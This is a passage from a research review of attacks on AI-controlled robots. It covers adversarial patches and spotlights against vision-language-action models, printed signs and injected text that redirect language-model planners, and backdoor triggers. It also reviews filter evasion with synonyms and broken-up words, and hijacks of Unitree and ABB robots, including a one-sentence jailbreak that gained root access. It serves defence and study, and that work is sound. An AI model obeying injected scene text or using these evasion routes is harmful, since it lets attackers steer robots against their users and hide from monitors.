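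The results support Fu and colleagues' argument most clearly for OpenVLA, since a simple picture of an arm doubled its failures but made little difference to the other models. Wang, Xu and Li found a stronger effect when they added a second robot arm to the simulated scene. OpenVLA's success rate fell to between 1% and 7%, and π0's to between 25% and 61%. A real second robot working nearby might disrupt such a model even without an attacker.

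Fu and colleagues also computed a patch from photographs of real robots and used it in the simulator, where it caused an average failure rate of 64% across 12 models. A patch can therefore still work on images that look very different from those used to compute it, though this result does not show that a printed copy would work on a real robot.

### Whether a patch can choose the motion

The failure rate does not distinguish between an arm that stopped, one that moved at random and one that went exactly where the attacker wanted. In the 2025 study, Taowen Wang and colleagues also included a targeted attack, intended to push parts of the movement towards chosen values. Later studies reuse that attack for comparison but report only how often the task failed, so their results do not show whether the arm moved as the attacker intended.

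Wang, Han and colleagues come closer to measuring the direction of the attack. Their method considers 100 possible directions, selects the one that would bend the arm's path most sharply, and computes a patch that should turn the model's movements that way. When the patch appeared, the model's next movement usually differed from the normal one by 30 to 60 degrees, but this angle doesn't measure how closely the movement matched the attacker's chosen direction. In example runs, the arm swung off course, tried to recover and went off course again. The patch may have biased the arm toward the chosen direction, but the published measurements establish only that it disrupted the arm's movement.

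Imitating the robot's arm might give an attacker more control. In the cup example, the direction and size of the error depend on where the patch is, so an attacker could in principle choose both by moving it. The error might then grow through feedback, because a real gripper appears closer to the cup as it moves, while a patch fixed to the table stays where it is. A model that mistakes the patch for the gripper could keep sending the same movement command until the arm hits something. VLA-Hijack was not designed to produce a chosen motion, and Fu and colleagues measured only failures. Recording the arm's path with the patch in different places would help settle whether the method can steer a robot.

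Watanabe and colleagues attacked a robot arm with a spotlight and measured how far it strayed from its normal path, which was as much as 115.5 centimetres in simulation. The attacker's software searched for a light that would cause a large error and make the task fail, but it did not steer the arm to a particular place, so the attack counts as disruption.

### Defences and attackers who know them

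A defence can look strong simply because the attacker in the test did not know about it. Wang, Han and colleagues found that JPEG compression and blurring, two simple ways to disturb a patch's fine detail, barely helped even against a patch that had not been adapted to them. The average failure rate it caused fell from 81% to 79% with compression and 80% with blurring. More ambitious defences change how the model is trained or compare the image with another source of information.

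Lu and colleagues tried adversarial training, fine-tuning the models on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained simulated camera attacks. Under medium blur, OpenVLA's success on the Object suite rose from zero to 67%, and OpenVLA-OFT's on the Long suite rose from 36% to 92%. Training helped OpenVLA much less with truncated images, and it still failed every task on the Long suite. Without an attack, OpenVLA's average success fell by only about 3 percentage points.

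But the tests used the same six kinds of attack as the training, at medium strength. Lu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the training and looked for a different weakness. They also tested the retrained models only in simulation, which matters because the simulated attacks had poorly predicted the results on the real arm.

Yin and Zhang trained OpenVLA to keep its attention on the relevant parts of the image. A teacher copy of the model received normal images, and a student copy received the same images with a patch added. Training adjusted how the student processed images until its attention matched the teacher's, both at each moment and in how it shifted over time. The trained model needs no extra computation while the robot works.

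The simulated attacker knew the defence and recomputed the patch with full access to the retrained model. Under that attack, the retrained model failed 25.9% of the time on average, compared with 23.3% without a patch and 100% for the original model. A model trained with an earlier kind of adversarial training still failed 96.6% of the time. On the real arm, the new defence raised success under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%, close to the normal 71.6%. The physical experiment comprised 2,000 trials, including those without an attack.

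This is the strongest result among these defences, but the recomputed patch used the same strategy of attracting attention. An attacker with another strategy, such as imitating the arm, might do better. The full test covered only OpenVLA. Some defences also seem to work by making a good patch harder to compute, without removing the weakness. Other researchers should try to break this defence before anyone relies on it.

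The defence by Wang, Xu and Li uses the robot's proprioception to check the camera image. The software calculates from the joint angles where the arm should appear in the image, then locates the parts of the image whose internal features look like a robot. If the two disagree too much, it raises an alarm. This resembles the residual check in control theory, but the software only has to predict the arm's position, not the whole image.

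The measure of disagreement is

D = √(p₁ × d₁² + p₂ × d₂² + …)

where each p is the share of the robot-like features found in one small square of the image, and d is the distance from that square to the arm's expected position. Suppose 80% of the robot-like features lie on the real arm and 20% on a patch ten squares away. D is then √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5 squares. In a normal image, where nearly all these features lie on the arm, D is close to zero. After an alarm, the software finds the squares that contribute most to the disagreement and excludes them from the model's attention, one after another, until D falls below the threshold or it reaches a preset limit.

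In the duck task without the defence, the patch cut the robot's successes from 19 to 5 in 20 trials. When the defence was added, the software detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials and the robot completed the task in 16 of them. In simulation, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 10% or less to between 40% and 75%, depending on the attack and the suite, without reducing normal performance much.

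The researchers also tested two attackers who tried to avoid detection. One computed a patch that kept the arm looking normal in the model's features. The other knew the whole detection method and tried to keep D small while still causing wrong movements. In both cases, the harder the attacker tried to avoid detection, the less harm the patch did, until it was no worse than random noise. These results are encouraging, but they come only from simulation, on one model and one suite.

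Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that the defence would miss a patch that makes the model mistake the cup for a bowl without disturbing its perception of the arm, because such a patch would not cause the disagreement the software looks for. The check also relies on a calibrated camera and accurate joint measurements, so an intruder on the robot's computer could defeat it by falsifying the reported joint angles.

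*CertVLA* (2026) aims for mathematically certified protection. It covers different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the model still produces consistent movements. According to Wang, Xu and Li, this takes a lot of computation because the model has to process the image several times for each decision. That is a serious drawback for a robot that must react quickly.

### When protection makes a robot ignore colour

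Training a model to withstand an attack can remove an ability the robot needs. Watanabe and colleagues found this using an attack that requires only a lamp. Without access to the model's internals, their software searched in simulation for the colour, height, brightness and beam width that disturbed the robot most. On three LIBERO suites, the best settings reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, from between 58% and 89% to zero. Randomly chosen spotlights cut it to between 8% and 22%. An attacker would have little need to search for the best settings, since these models failed under most unfamiliar lighting.

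The obvious remedy is to randomly change the colours and brightness of the training images. In simulation, this appeared to work, as the model succeeded about as often under the spotlight as without it. However, its success rate also hardly changed when the researchers gave it black-and-white images. It had learned to complete the tasks without using colour, because the objects in LIBERO usually differ in shape or position as well.

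Real tasks can depend on colour. When the researchers asked a real arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball, the original model succeeded in 79% of trials under normal light, but the retrained model succeeded in only 49%. In 90% of its failures, the retrained model picked up the wrong ball, so it chose between the two about as well as if it were guessing. Random hue changes can cause this because they turn a red ball blue in the training image while the instruction still calls it red.

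Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed during training and varied only the saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The resulting SmolVLA model picked up the correct ball and completed the task in 95% of trials under normal light and 89% under the spotlight. The original model succeeded in 21% of trials under the spotlight. They did not test lights that change during a task, or an attacker who adjusts the light in response to the robot's movements.

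The same training helped a larger model, π0.5, much less with coloured balls. After the training, it succeeded in 51% of trials under normal light and 55% under attack, because it often picked the wrong colour even with its original training and normal lighting. On a task where colour did not matter, the training raised its success under attack from 25% to 78%. A test with only one ball would have made the defence look equally good for both models.

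## Experiments on robots planned by language models

An attacker may be able to redirect a robot with a printed sign if a language model plans its actions, because the model can read the sign. In experiments, signs led planners to choose an unsafe rooftop, a path towards an obstacle or the wrong basket for fruit. Signs let an attacker control the outcome more precisely than researchers have shown with computed patches on VLA models, but the attacker can only choose among the actions available to the planner. Most of these studies recorded the planner's answers without having a robot act on them.

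### Why a planner can mistake a sign for an order

A planner that works with images receives a camera picture and the user's instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe such a model as

output = L(V(image), T(instruction))

where V and T convert the image and the instruction into the same kind of numerical representation, and the language model L processes the two together. The model learned in training to find meaning in both. Nothing in this structure reserves the right to give orders to one of them, so words in the picture can affect the plan in much the same way as the user's words.

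Other planners receive only text. Separate programs read the writing in an image, transcribe speech or summarise lidar distances in a sentence, and the planner gets the results alongside its task. It then returns a plan or the name of a ready-made skill, such as turning left.

Prompt injection is the insertion of text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text did not come from the user. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which changes the task before it reaches the planner, from indirect injection, which puts text where the robot will observe it, such as on a sign on a wall.

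If engineers made a robot ignore all writing, it could not do the many tasks that require reading. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs, which autonomous vehicles already have difficulty with. A household robot may have to read the label on a bottle.

Written text can also mislead a robot without giving it an order. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes stickers that carry the name of the object a household robot is looking for. These can make the recognition software mistake the wrong object for the right one, and the robot delivers it without detecting the error. This counts as steering on the scale of leverage because the attacker changes which object the robot fetches for the user. A sign counts as command when the planner follows it as an instruction.

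### Signs that an attacker tests in advance

Burbano and colleagues used one language model to write signs for attacking another. The first model proposed short phrases, and the researchers added each phrase to pictures of the scene and recorded whether the target model gave the answer they wanted. The first model used these results to propose new phrases. A second search then varied the sign's colours. The attacker needs to know the target's standing instructions and be able to send it test images, but doesn't need access to its internals.

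The researchers attacked GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 in three tasks. One drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing, another had to find a police car, and a self-driving system had to decide what to do at a junction or crossing. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images not used to design the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
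|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rooftop | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so in the driving task the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, to 51%. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was more vulnerable to one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition.

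Wording mattered most. In the rooftop task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase succeeded in 6% of cases even with the best colours. Phrases from the search succeeded in about 26% of cases in plain colours and 73% in the best ones. UC Santa Cruz's account of the work, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, says it is not yet clear why appearance has an effect.

In a simulator where the drone followed the model's choice, it always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign. When the hazardous roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The sign changed which roof the drone landed on, but the drone was still carrying out its emergency landing.

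The researchers also printed signs for a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. They took photographs from the car's position and asked each model whether to continue or stop. GPT-4o chose to continue in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one at the side. For InternVL, the corresponding figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. The comparison photographs contained no sign, so they don't show what effect a harmless sign would have had, but it would be unlikely to raise GPT-4o's rate that much.

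Burbano and colleagues reproduce an explanation in which GPT-4o identified moving forward as a collision risk but treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe. The model had detected the obstacle, so better object recognition would not have prevented this mistake.

### Distance, angle and light

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, designed signs that should work even if the attacker doesn't know what the user has asked the robot to do and never queries the robot. They generated about 100 candidate texts, kept those that a separate vision model could read most reliably, and placed them where another model's attention was strongest.

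The texts addressed the planner by name. In a small preliminary test, all four models followed a written instruction that used their assigned name, and none followed one that used a different name. Two also followed an instruction with no name. Keeping a robot's name secret might therefore prevent some signs from working, but it would be a weak defence, and people have to know the name of a robot they talk to.

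In simulation, attack success rates ranged from 16% to 98% across ten models and three kinds of task. In the physical tests, a wheeled vehicle sent its camera images to a server, where a model chose one of six actions: stop, turn left, turn right, move forward, step back or declare the task complete. The signs succeeded 80% of the time on Llama 3.2 and 92% to 98% on the other five models.

These rates may overstate how often the attack worked. Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the model's answer, so a model that mentioned the word while refusing the instruction would also count. Their tables also don't report how often the word appeared when there was no sign, and a model might choose an ordinary action such as stopping anyway.

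Success fell sharply when the sign was hard to read. The ranges below cover the six models in the physical tests.

| Condition | Easy to read | Intermediate | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Day: 61–100% | Dusk: 62–98% | Night: 55–97% |
| Distance | 1 m: 81–99% | 3 m: 50–89% | 5 m: 5–36% |
| Viewing angle | Head-on: 67–99% | 45°: 53–82% | 60°: 3–31% |
| Blur from the road surface | Clear: 67–99% | Moderate: 64–82% | Strong: 25–55% |

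Darkness made little difference, but the figures do not support the paper's claim that the attack is highly robust to changes in viewing angle. At 60 degrees every model followed the sign less than a third of the time, although human volunteers still rated the text as moderately legible. The attack has a limit of a few metres, but a robot that moves towards a sign soon gets a clearer view, and larger lettering would extend the range.

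### When the attacker just leaves a note

Attacks succeeded much less often in an experiment with ordinary, unoptimised notes. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace containing fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. The planner had to put a fruit in the blue basket. A paper note on the table was meant to change its choice, and was written as a label, a new sorting rule, a claim of authority or a contradiction of the user.

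The researchers tested 20 notes with three table layouts and three versions of the user's command, without moving the robot's arm. They counted a trial as a success only if the planner chose the object and basket that the attacker wanted, which is a stricter test than looking for a word in its answer. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

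The total of 5,670 trials makes the experiment look larger than it was. The researchers repeated each combination ten times with the models' randomness switched off, so most repetitions probably gave the same answer. Each model faced 180 different combinations of note, layout and command, which is still enough to show a large difference between Qwen and the other two.

All three experiments with signs tested GPT-4o. It followed about a quarter of the printed notes in the sorting task, but roughly 90% of the signs in the physical tests by Burbano and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues. This gap shows how much the attacker's preparation and how results are counted can matter, although preparation cannot be the only reason because the tasks also differed. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

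The notes succeeded more often when the user's command stated the full sorting rule than when it only named the blue basket. The success rates were 32% and 19% with GPT-4o, and 41% and 21% with Gemini. Perhaps a written rule on the table overrides another rule more easily than it overrides a definite destination, but the experiment did not test this.

When an attack succeeded, the model's explanation mentioned the note 99.9% of the time. A program could therefore flag any plan whose explanation relies on writing in the scene and ask a person to confirm it, though it would also flag plans that rely on legitimate labels.

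### A false lidar summary and a cautious planner

An attacker can also mislead a planner with false facts that contain no instruction. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested this on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that runs ROS 2. One program grouped 360 lidar distances into eight directions, kept the shortest in each and described the surroundings in words. Another program inserted the description into the planner's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model normally trusts most. The planner could tell the robot to move forward, turn left or stop.

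Dorzhiev published false lidar readings on the ROS 2 network and ran each case 30 times with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Directions reported as blocked | Planner's choice |
|---|---|
| None | Move forward |
| Front only | Turn left, 30 of 30 |
| All eight | Stop, 30 of 30 |
| All except the front | Stop, 30 of 30 |

In the last case, the robot stopped even though the way ahead was clear both in reality and in the false summary. Dorzhiev explains this by a "boxed-in" rule, under which the planner halts when obstacles nearly surround the robot. The paper also calls the rule a heuristic, so the model may have applied it without a written instruction. The rule is sensible if the readings are true, since a robot in a crowd should not push through the only gap. The attacker triggered it when it was not needed, and in the logs the robot would appear to have been cautious and behaved correctly.

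The attacker could choose whether the robot turned or halted, and so could steer it, but only within three possible moves. However, the attacker had access to the robot's network, which Dorzhiev acknowledges would also allow direct velocity commands. The false readings are useful mainly for hiding the attack, because a monitor that accepts any movement the planner has approved would not flag the resulting movement.

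An attacker without access to the network would have to produce the false readings with a laser. Because the summary keeps only the shortest distance in each direction, one false point could mark a whole direction as blocked, so the attacker would not need to fake a convincing wall. Blocking seven directions at once would still be hard with a laser that reaches the lidar from one side. Nobody has tested this laser attack on a planner.

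Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, injected short phrases that resembled safety alerts into a robot's audio channel. These phrases could make the planner halt or disrupt its task, and the attacker did not have to persuade the model to break a rule. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) considers attacks in which text in the scene makes the planner reason for longer, which delays its decision.

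### Which models resisted injected instructions

Dorzhiev also tested three texts meant to send the robot to a different zone. One was an open request for the model to ignore its task, and the other two imitated the formatting that marks a system message or a new instruction. Each figure below is the share of 100 runs in which the robot went to the attacker's zone.

| Model | Open request | Imitated system message | Imitated instruction format |
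|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The largest Llama model was more vulnerable than the smallest, so size alone does not protect a planner. Dorzhiev suggests that training taught two of the models to recognise the familiar wording of an attack but not its other forms. The experiment used only one text of each kind, so a result of 100% means that one particular text worked every time. It is weak evidence of how often a new text would work.

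Speech recognition garbled the third text so badly that the word error rate was 92%, yet DeepSeek still sent the robot to the attacker's zone in 29 of 30 runs. A language model can recover the meaning of a damaged sentence, which helps both attackers and ordinary users with bad microphones.

### Triggers planted in the model

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the model in advance so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, which may be an ordinary object in the camera's view. Samarakoon and colleagues cite TrojanRobot, which put such triggers into camera-based robot policies. MuTRAP, an October 2026 study, also concerns planted triggers and includes a defence called PROTEA.

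In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the model in advance so that a trigger causes a chosen action, and the sensor only delivers the trigger. The object in front of the camera need not contain an instruction or resemble the result. Liu and colleagues therefore count backdoors as attacks on the model's development and supply, even when the trigger is visual. If the trigger is an ordinary mug, a filter for suspicious text would find nothing in the image, and comparing sensors would only confirm that the mug is there. The robot's owner needs to know who trained the model and whether anyone changed it afterwards.

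### How the list of skills limits the attacker

A planner can only request what the software below it offers. In the sorting task, a note could at most change the object or the basket. In Dorzhiev's lidar test, the planner had three moves to choose from. An attacker who completely controlled either planner could not have made the robot open a door, because neither planner had a skill for it.

Even a short list of actions can give an attacker a lot of control if they can choose from it repeatedly. Ling and colleagues' six actions allow 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, different sequences over ten decisions. An attacker who could change the text on a screen at each step might guide the vehicle around a building. A single printed sign gives much less control because it shows the same order each time the robot reads it and stops working once the robot has passed.

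Some planners write code instead of choosing from a fixed list of skills. Code can combine skills in ways the developer did not foresee, so the attacker's options depend on which functions the code may call and what values it may pass to them. A function that moves an arm to any position gives an attacker more options than one that places an object in a basket.

Checks below the planner block some dangerous actions. In the test with the robotic car, a separate distance sensor able to stop the motors could have prevented a collision whatever the planner decided. The same safeguard would not stop a robot from putting a banana in the wrong basket, because that movement is physically safe. False obstacles would also make it stop the robot.

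In a humanoid, a sign does not disturb the balance controller, so a misdirected robot may arrive safely at a place the attacker chose.

The last limit is how often the model follows text that it finds. A planner that has many skills but rarely follows notes may be safer than one that has few skills but usually follows them, depending on what the skills can do. Qwen's 5% in the sorting task is much lower than GPT-4o's 27%, but an attacker who can leave a note every day has many chances and needs only one of them to work.

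### Defences and what still gets through

The simplest defence is to instruct the planner, in its standing instructions, not to follow any writing that appears in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues found this 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A two-stage verification was 85% to 100% effective. Hiding all text in the image before the planner received the image stopped every attack in their benchmark.

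Ling and colleagues compared strict defences, which hide or ignore all writing, with looser ones that target only suspicious writing. Hiding all writing worked best against attacks, but it would also remove street signs and labels the robot needs. The looser defences preserved more of the robot's abilities but let more attacks through, because a harmful sign need not contain any suspicious words.

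Dorzhiev built a two-stage filter. Fixed rules first checked messages for known attack phrases and formats, and a second language model then assessed those that seemed doubtful. The filter reduced the average success rate of the original attacks from 83.5% to zero. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised texts, 30 times each. Attacks got through in 58 of the 570 trials, all from two texts, one with unfamiliar synonyms and one with its words broken up. The rules had passed both as harmless, so the second model never examined them.

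The filter raised no false alarms on 20 ordinary commands, but this is weak evidence that it would rarely block legitimate commands in practice. A filter that wrongly blocked 10% of such commands would still raise no false alarms in a test of 20 about one time in eight. All 20 commands named a single zone. One of the filter's rules blocks any message that names both zones, so it would presumably reject a legitimate order to carry a box from one to the other.

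The filter did not inspect the lidar summary. Authentication on the ROS 2 network would stop an unauthorised program from publishing false readings, but it would not stop a laser aimed at the sensor. Comparing the lidar with a camera, or with its own earlier readings, could help against both attacks. In Dorzhiev's test, the distance in a blocked direction was 0.3 metres instead of 3.5. If it changed between two readings a tenth of a second apart, the obstacle would have approached at 32 metres per second, which is implausibly fast indoors. An attacker could avoid this check on earlier readings by making the false obstacles approach at walking speed. None of the experiments on planners measured how well such comparisons work. The best available evidence is from a different task, in which Nagata and colleagues compared lidar and inertial estimates.

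A plan checker compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. In the sorting task, a few lines of ordinary code could reject a plan that puts a banana in the red basket when the user named the blue one. The rooftop task is harder to protect this way. The user asked for a safe roof, and the planner has classified its chosen roof as safe, so the plan appears to match the request. The checker would need evidence about the roof from a source that the sign can't influence.

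Separating instructions from observations would address the cause more directly. The robot could accept orders only from an authenticated user and treat everything else it reads as information. Burbano and colleagues think this suits a household with a few known people but not a street or a disaster area, where a stranger's warning may be urgent and correct. Steinberg and Gal found a similar trade-off when they tested seven defences that only changed the prompt. A robot that ignores every unfamiliar voice is harder for an attacker to stop, but it may keep moving when a bystander shouts that a child is behind it.

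## Security audits of robots on sale, and recorded incidents

An attacker who breaks into a robot's main computer can give the robot orders without misleading any of its sensors. Researchers have done this to a factory arm and several humanoids that anyone can buy. Their audits prove that these robots had exploitable flaws, but not that criminals use those flaws. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a confirmed malicious attack on a humanoid.

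An audit's findings usually apply to every robot with the same software version, because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. An update can make the findings obsolete within days. Audits are also a poor way to compare makers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, explains that researchers concentrate on the Chinese maker Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. The long list of flaws found in Unitree's robots therefore doesn't show that its competitors' robots are safer.

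### A factory arm with a false display

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) examined an ABB IRB 140, a six-jointed arm that works inside a safety cage. Its main computer plans the movements, and a second computer runs the control loops for the joints. The operator programs and supervises the arm from a handheld screen called a teach pendant. The researchers found fixed passwords in the software, memory errors, and a pendant that accepted new firmware without checking who had made it. An attacker on the robot's network could take full control of the main computer without a valid account.

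They then tested separately what such an attacker could do. In one test they halved the constant that sets how hard the first joint's motor pushes to correct an error in the joint's angle, so the joint followed its target less closely. When the arm moved along a straight line, its path differed from the normal one by less than 2 millimetres. An operator would probably not notice this error, but it could ruin a precisely machined part. This counts as bias at most, because the size of the error also depends on the arm's movement.

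Another test was meant to deceive the operator by changing only the pendant's display. The display showed manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. Someone trusting the display could have walked up to an arm that the attacker could start.

Changing the calibration would give an attacker more precise control. A controller adds a stored correction to each joint sensor's reading. If an attacker raises that correction by 1 degree, the controller stops the joint 1 degree short of its target. At the end of a straight arm 80 centimetres long, the error is

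80 × sin(1°) ≈ 1.4 centimetres

The error stays constant while the false value remains in memory, whereas an attacker with a loudspeaker has to keep retuning the sound. Quarta and colleagues prepared calibration files meant to force the joints past their limits, but did not run them because they could have wrecked the arm. A technician who normally operated the arm confirmed that the files would be destructive. The study demonstrated a small change in motion and a false display, but did not combine the two.

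ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws. The arm also had a safety board that blocked it in dangerous conditions. The board was made mostly of relays and simple circuits, and users could not reprogram it. ABB's YuMi, a robot that works next to people without a cage, relied more on software. The researchers inferred from its code that an attacker might be able to switch it from manual to automatic mode, but they had no YuMi to test this on.

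To find out whether attackers could reach such robots, Quarta and colleagues spent about two weeks searching two services that index devices on the internet. They found 28 industrial robots with a reachable file server, and at least one of the servers let anybody log in. They did not connect to the robots, so their results are evidence that robots were exposed but not that any were attacked.

### Unitree's shared keys and open internal traffic

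In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw called UniPwn, which IEEE Spectrum believed to be the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. It affected Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 quadrupeds. Owners use Bluetooth to tell these robots which Wi-Fi network to join. Every robot encrypted this exchange with the same keys, which Makris had already made public. The software could also run part of the network details as a command with root privileges, which give unrestricted control of the operating system.

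Security researchers call this command injection. The machine treats data as a command, as it does when a planner follows a sign on a wall. But here the command goes to the operating system, so the attacker isn't limited to the skills a planner can choose from.

The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only disrupts the robot by restarting it, but the same access would allow much more. They had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. The *Andreas Makris* page on Exploit Intel, an index of published exploits, lists G1 firmware before version 1.4.4 as affected, which suggests that 1.4.4 contains the fix.

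Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, also studied what data the G1 sends out. In a ten-minute recording, the robot sent a status report to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The reports included the robot's orientation and the torque and temperature of every joint. The researchers call the G1 a "covert surveillance node", but acknowledge that they could not confirm from the recording that it sends audio or video.

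Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes averages about 120 bits a second, but the paper gives a rate of about 1 million bits a second for the same connection without explaining the difference. A comparison table also lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts the paper's finding about the Bluetooth keys.

The G1's internal traffic matters more to an attacker interested in movement. The robot's programs exchange sensor data without encryption through DDS, the ROS 2 messaging standard, so anyone on the same local network can read the joint measurements. An attacker could use these measurements to adjust an acoustic attack, instead of inferring its effect from the robot's behaviour.

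*CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes missing authentication in Unitree's Go2 robot. The robot's DDS middleware runs with its security features off, so someone on the same network can run programs with root privileges. A program planted this way survives a restart.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran an AI agent on the G1's own computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's servers, but the researchers did not carry them out. An attacker can therefore use a hijacked humanoid as a computer inside someone's building without ever moving the robot.

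### Takeovers by voice and by radio

At GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai in late 2025, participants took control of a robot by talking to it. They exploited a flaw in the robot's built-in AI agent, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). The robot then walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

Researchers from Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, presented a similar attack that December at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3) in Hamburg. According to *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu's summary of the talk, one spoken or typed sentence was enough to get past the restrictions on a Unitree humanoid's language-model agent and gain root privileges, which give full control of the computer. This was possible because the agent could reach the operating system.

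The team also attacked the radio link between the G1 and its handheld remote control. heise online's *39C3* reports that the link had no encryption and very weak authentication. In a recorded demonstration, the researchers controlled a G1 without having touched it or known its pairing password. They did not need to break into the main computer, because the robot accepted their signals as its owner's. Unitree said that only the next generation of hardware could fix the flaw, so owners of existing robots cannot expect an update to fix it.

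In Qiao's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (2025), a reporter watched Shipei Qu of Darknavy take over a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, not counting earlier research and preparation, the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The team also took control of a quadruped from another maker, Deep Robotics, within an hour.

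Lin Yipei, an engineer whom Qiao interviewed, blames the industry's stage of development. Most of Unitree's quadrupeds went to researchers, teachers and hobbyists, who want remote login and direct control of the motors. Makers often leave both switched on, whereas car makers usually turn such functions off before selling a vehicle. Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025.

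### UniBLEed

In August 2026, after about three months of work on the robot, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over a G1, known together as UniBLEed. Both give an attacker root privileges on the computer that controls the motors, camera and speakers.

Exploiting one vulnerability, CVE-2026-76639, requires access to the robot's network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes it to a combination of missing authentication, a badly protected key and a chatbot service that did not properly check where it stored uploaded files. These flaws let an attacker place a program where the robot would run it.

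The other, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth and exploits a memory error. The attacker also needed a secret key from the robot. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the robot released this key only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service did so for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that person owned the robot.

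The Russian magazine Xakep reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots running firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Even if version 1.4.4 fixed the 2025 flaw, owners who kept their robots up to date were still exposed to the new attacks.

Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000. To use the Bluetooth route, an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The check does not fix the memory error or the network-side flaws. Xakep reports that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not announced whether any public firmware contained them. The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version either (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

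| Finding | Access needed | What researchers controlled | Robots | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB arm, 2017 | Robot's network | A control constant and the operator's display, in separate tests | 1 | ABB patched or mitigated the flaws |
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Bluetooth range | Main computer; the published version restarts the robot | Four models; number of units not given | Unitree promised updates |
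| GEEKCon, late 2025 | Being heard by the robot | Walking and a punch | 2, including one reached from the first | None reported |
| G1 remote control, December 2025 | Radio range | Movement, through the owner's control channel | 1 in the recorded demonstration | Next hardware generation only |
| UniBLEed, August 2026 | Robot's network, or Bluetooth range and a key | Main computer | 4 | Cloud check added; no confirmed firmware fix |

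### From the main computer to a chosen movement

A false sensor reading has to pass through the estimator and the behavioural model before it affects the robot's movement, but an attacker with root privileges can send movement commands directly. They can also read the robot's state at every step and falsify any measurement by exactly the amount they choose, like the strongest attackers considered in control theory. Laflamme warns that an intruder on the G1 could also disable collision detection and other safety checks. Encrypting the messages between the robot's parts would not stop such an intruder, because the main computer has to hold the keys.

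How much work an attacker has to do depends on which layer of the robot's control software they take over. Commanding a ready-made skill or a walking speed is easiest because the robot's own policy handles the balance, but it limits the attacker to movements the maker has provided. Controlling the motors directly allows any movement the body can physically make, provided the attacker's program also keeps the robot upright. That program would have to correct the robot's posture tens or hundreds of times a second, so it would probably have to run on the robot rather than on a distant laptop.

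According to heise online, the Darknavy team needed two weeks to undo the protection on the G1's control software before they could change it. They then unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on the cheaper version and made the robot punch a dummy when it heard a codeword. An attacker who wants a new movement may be able to save time by adapting published research, since many laboratories train policies for the G1. Once the program works, copying it to another robot of the same model takes little effort.

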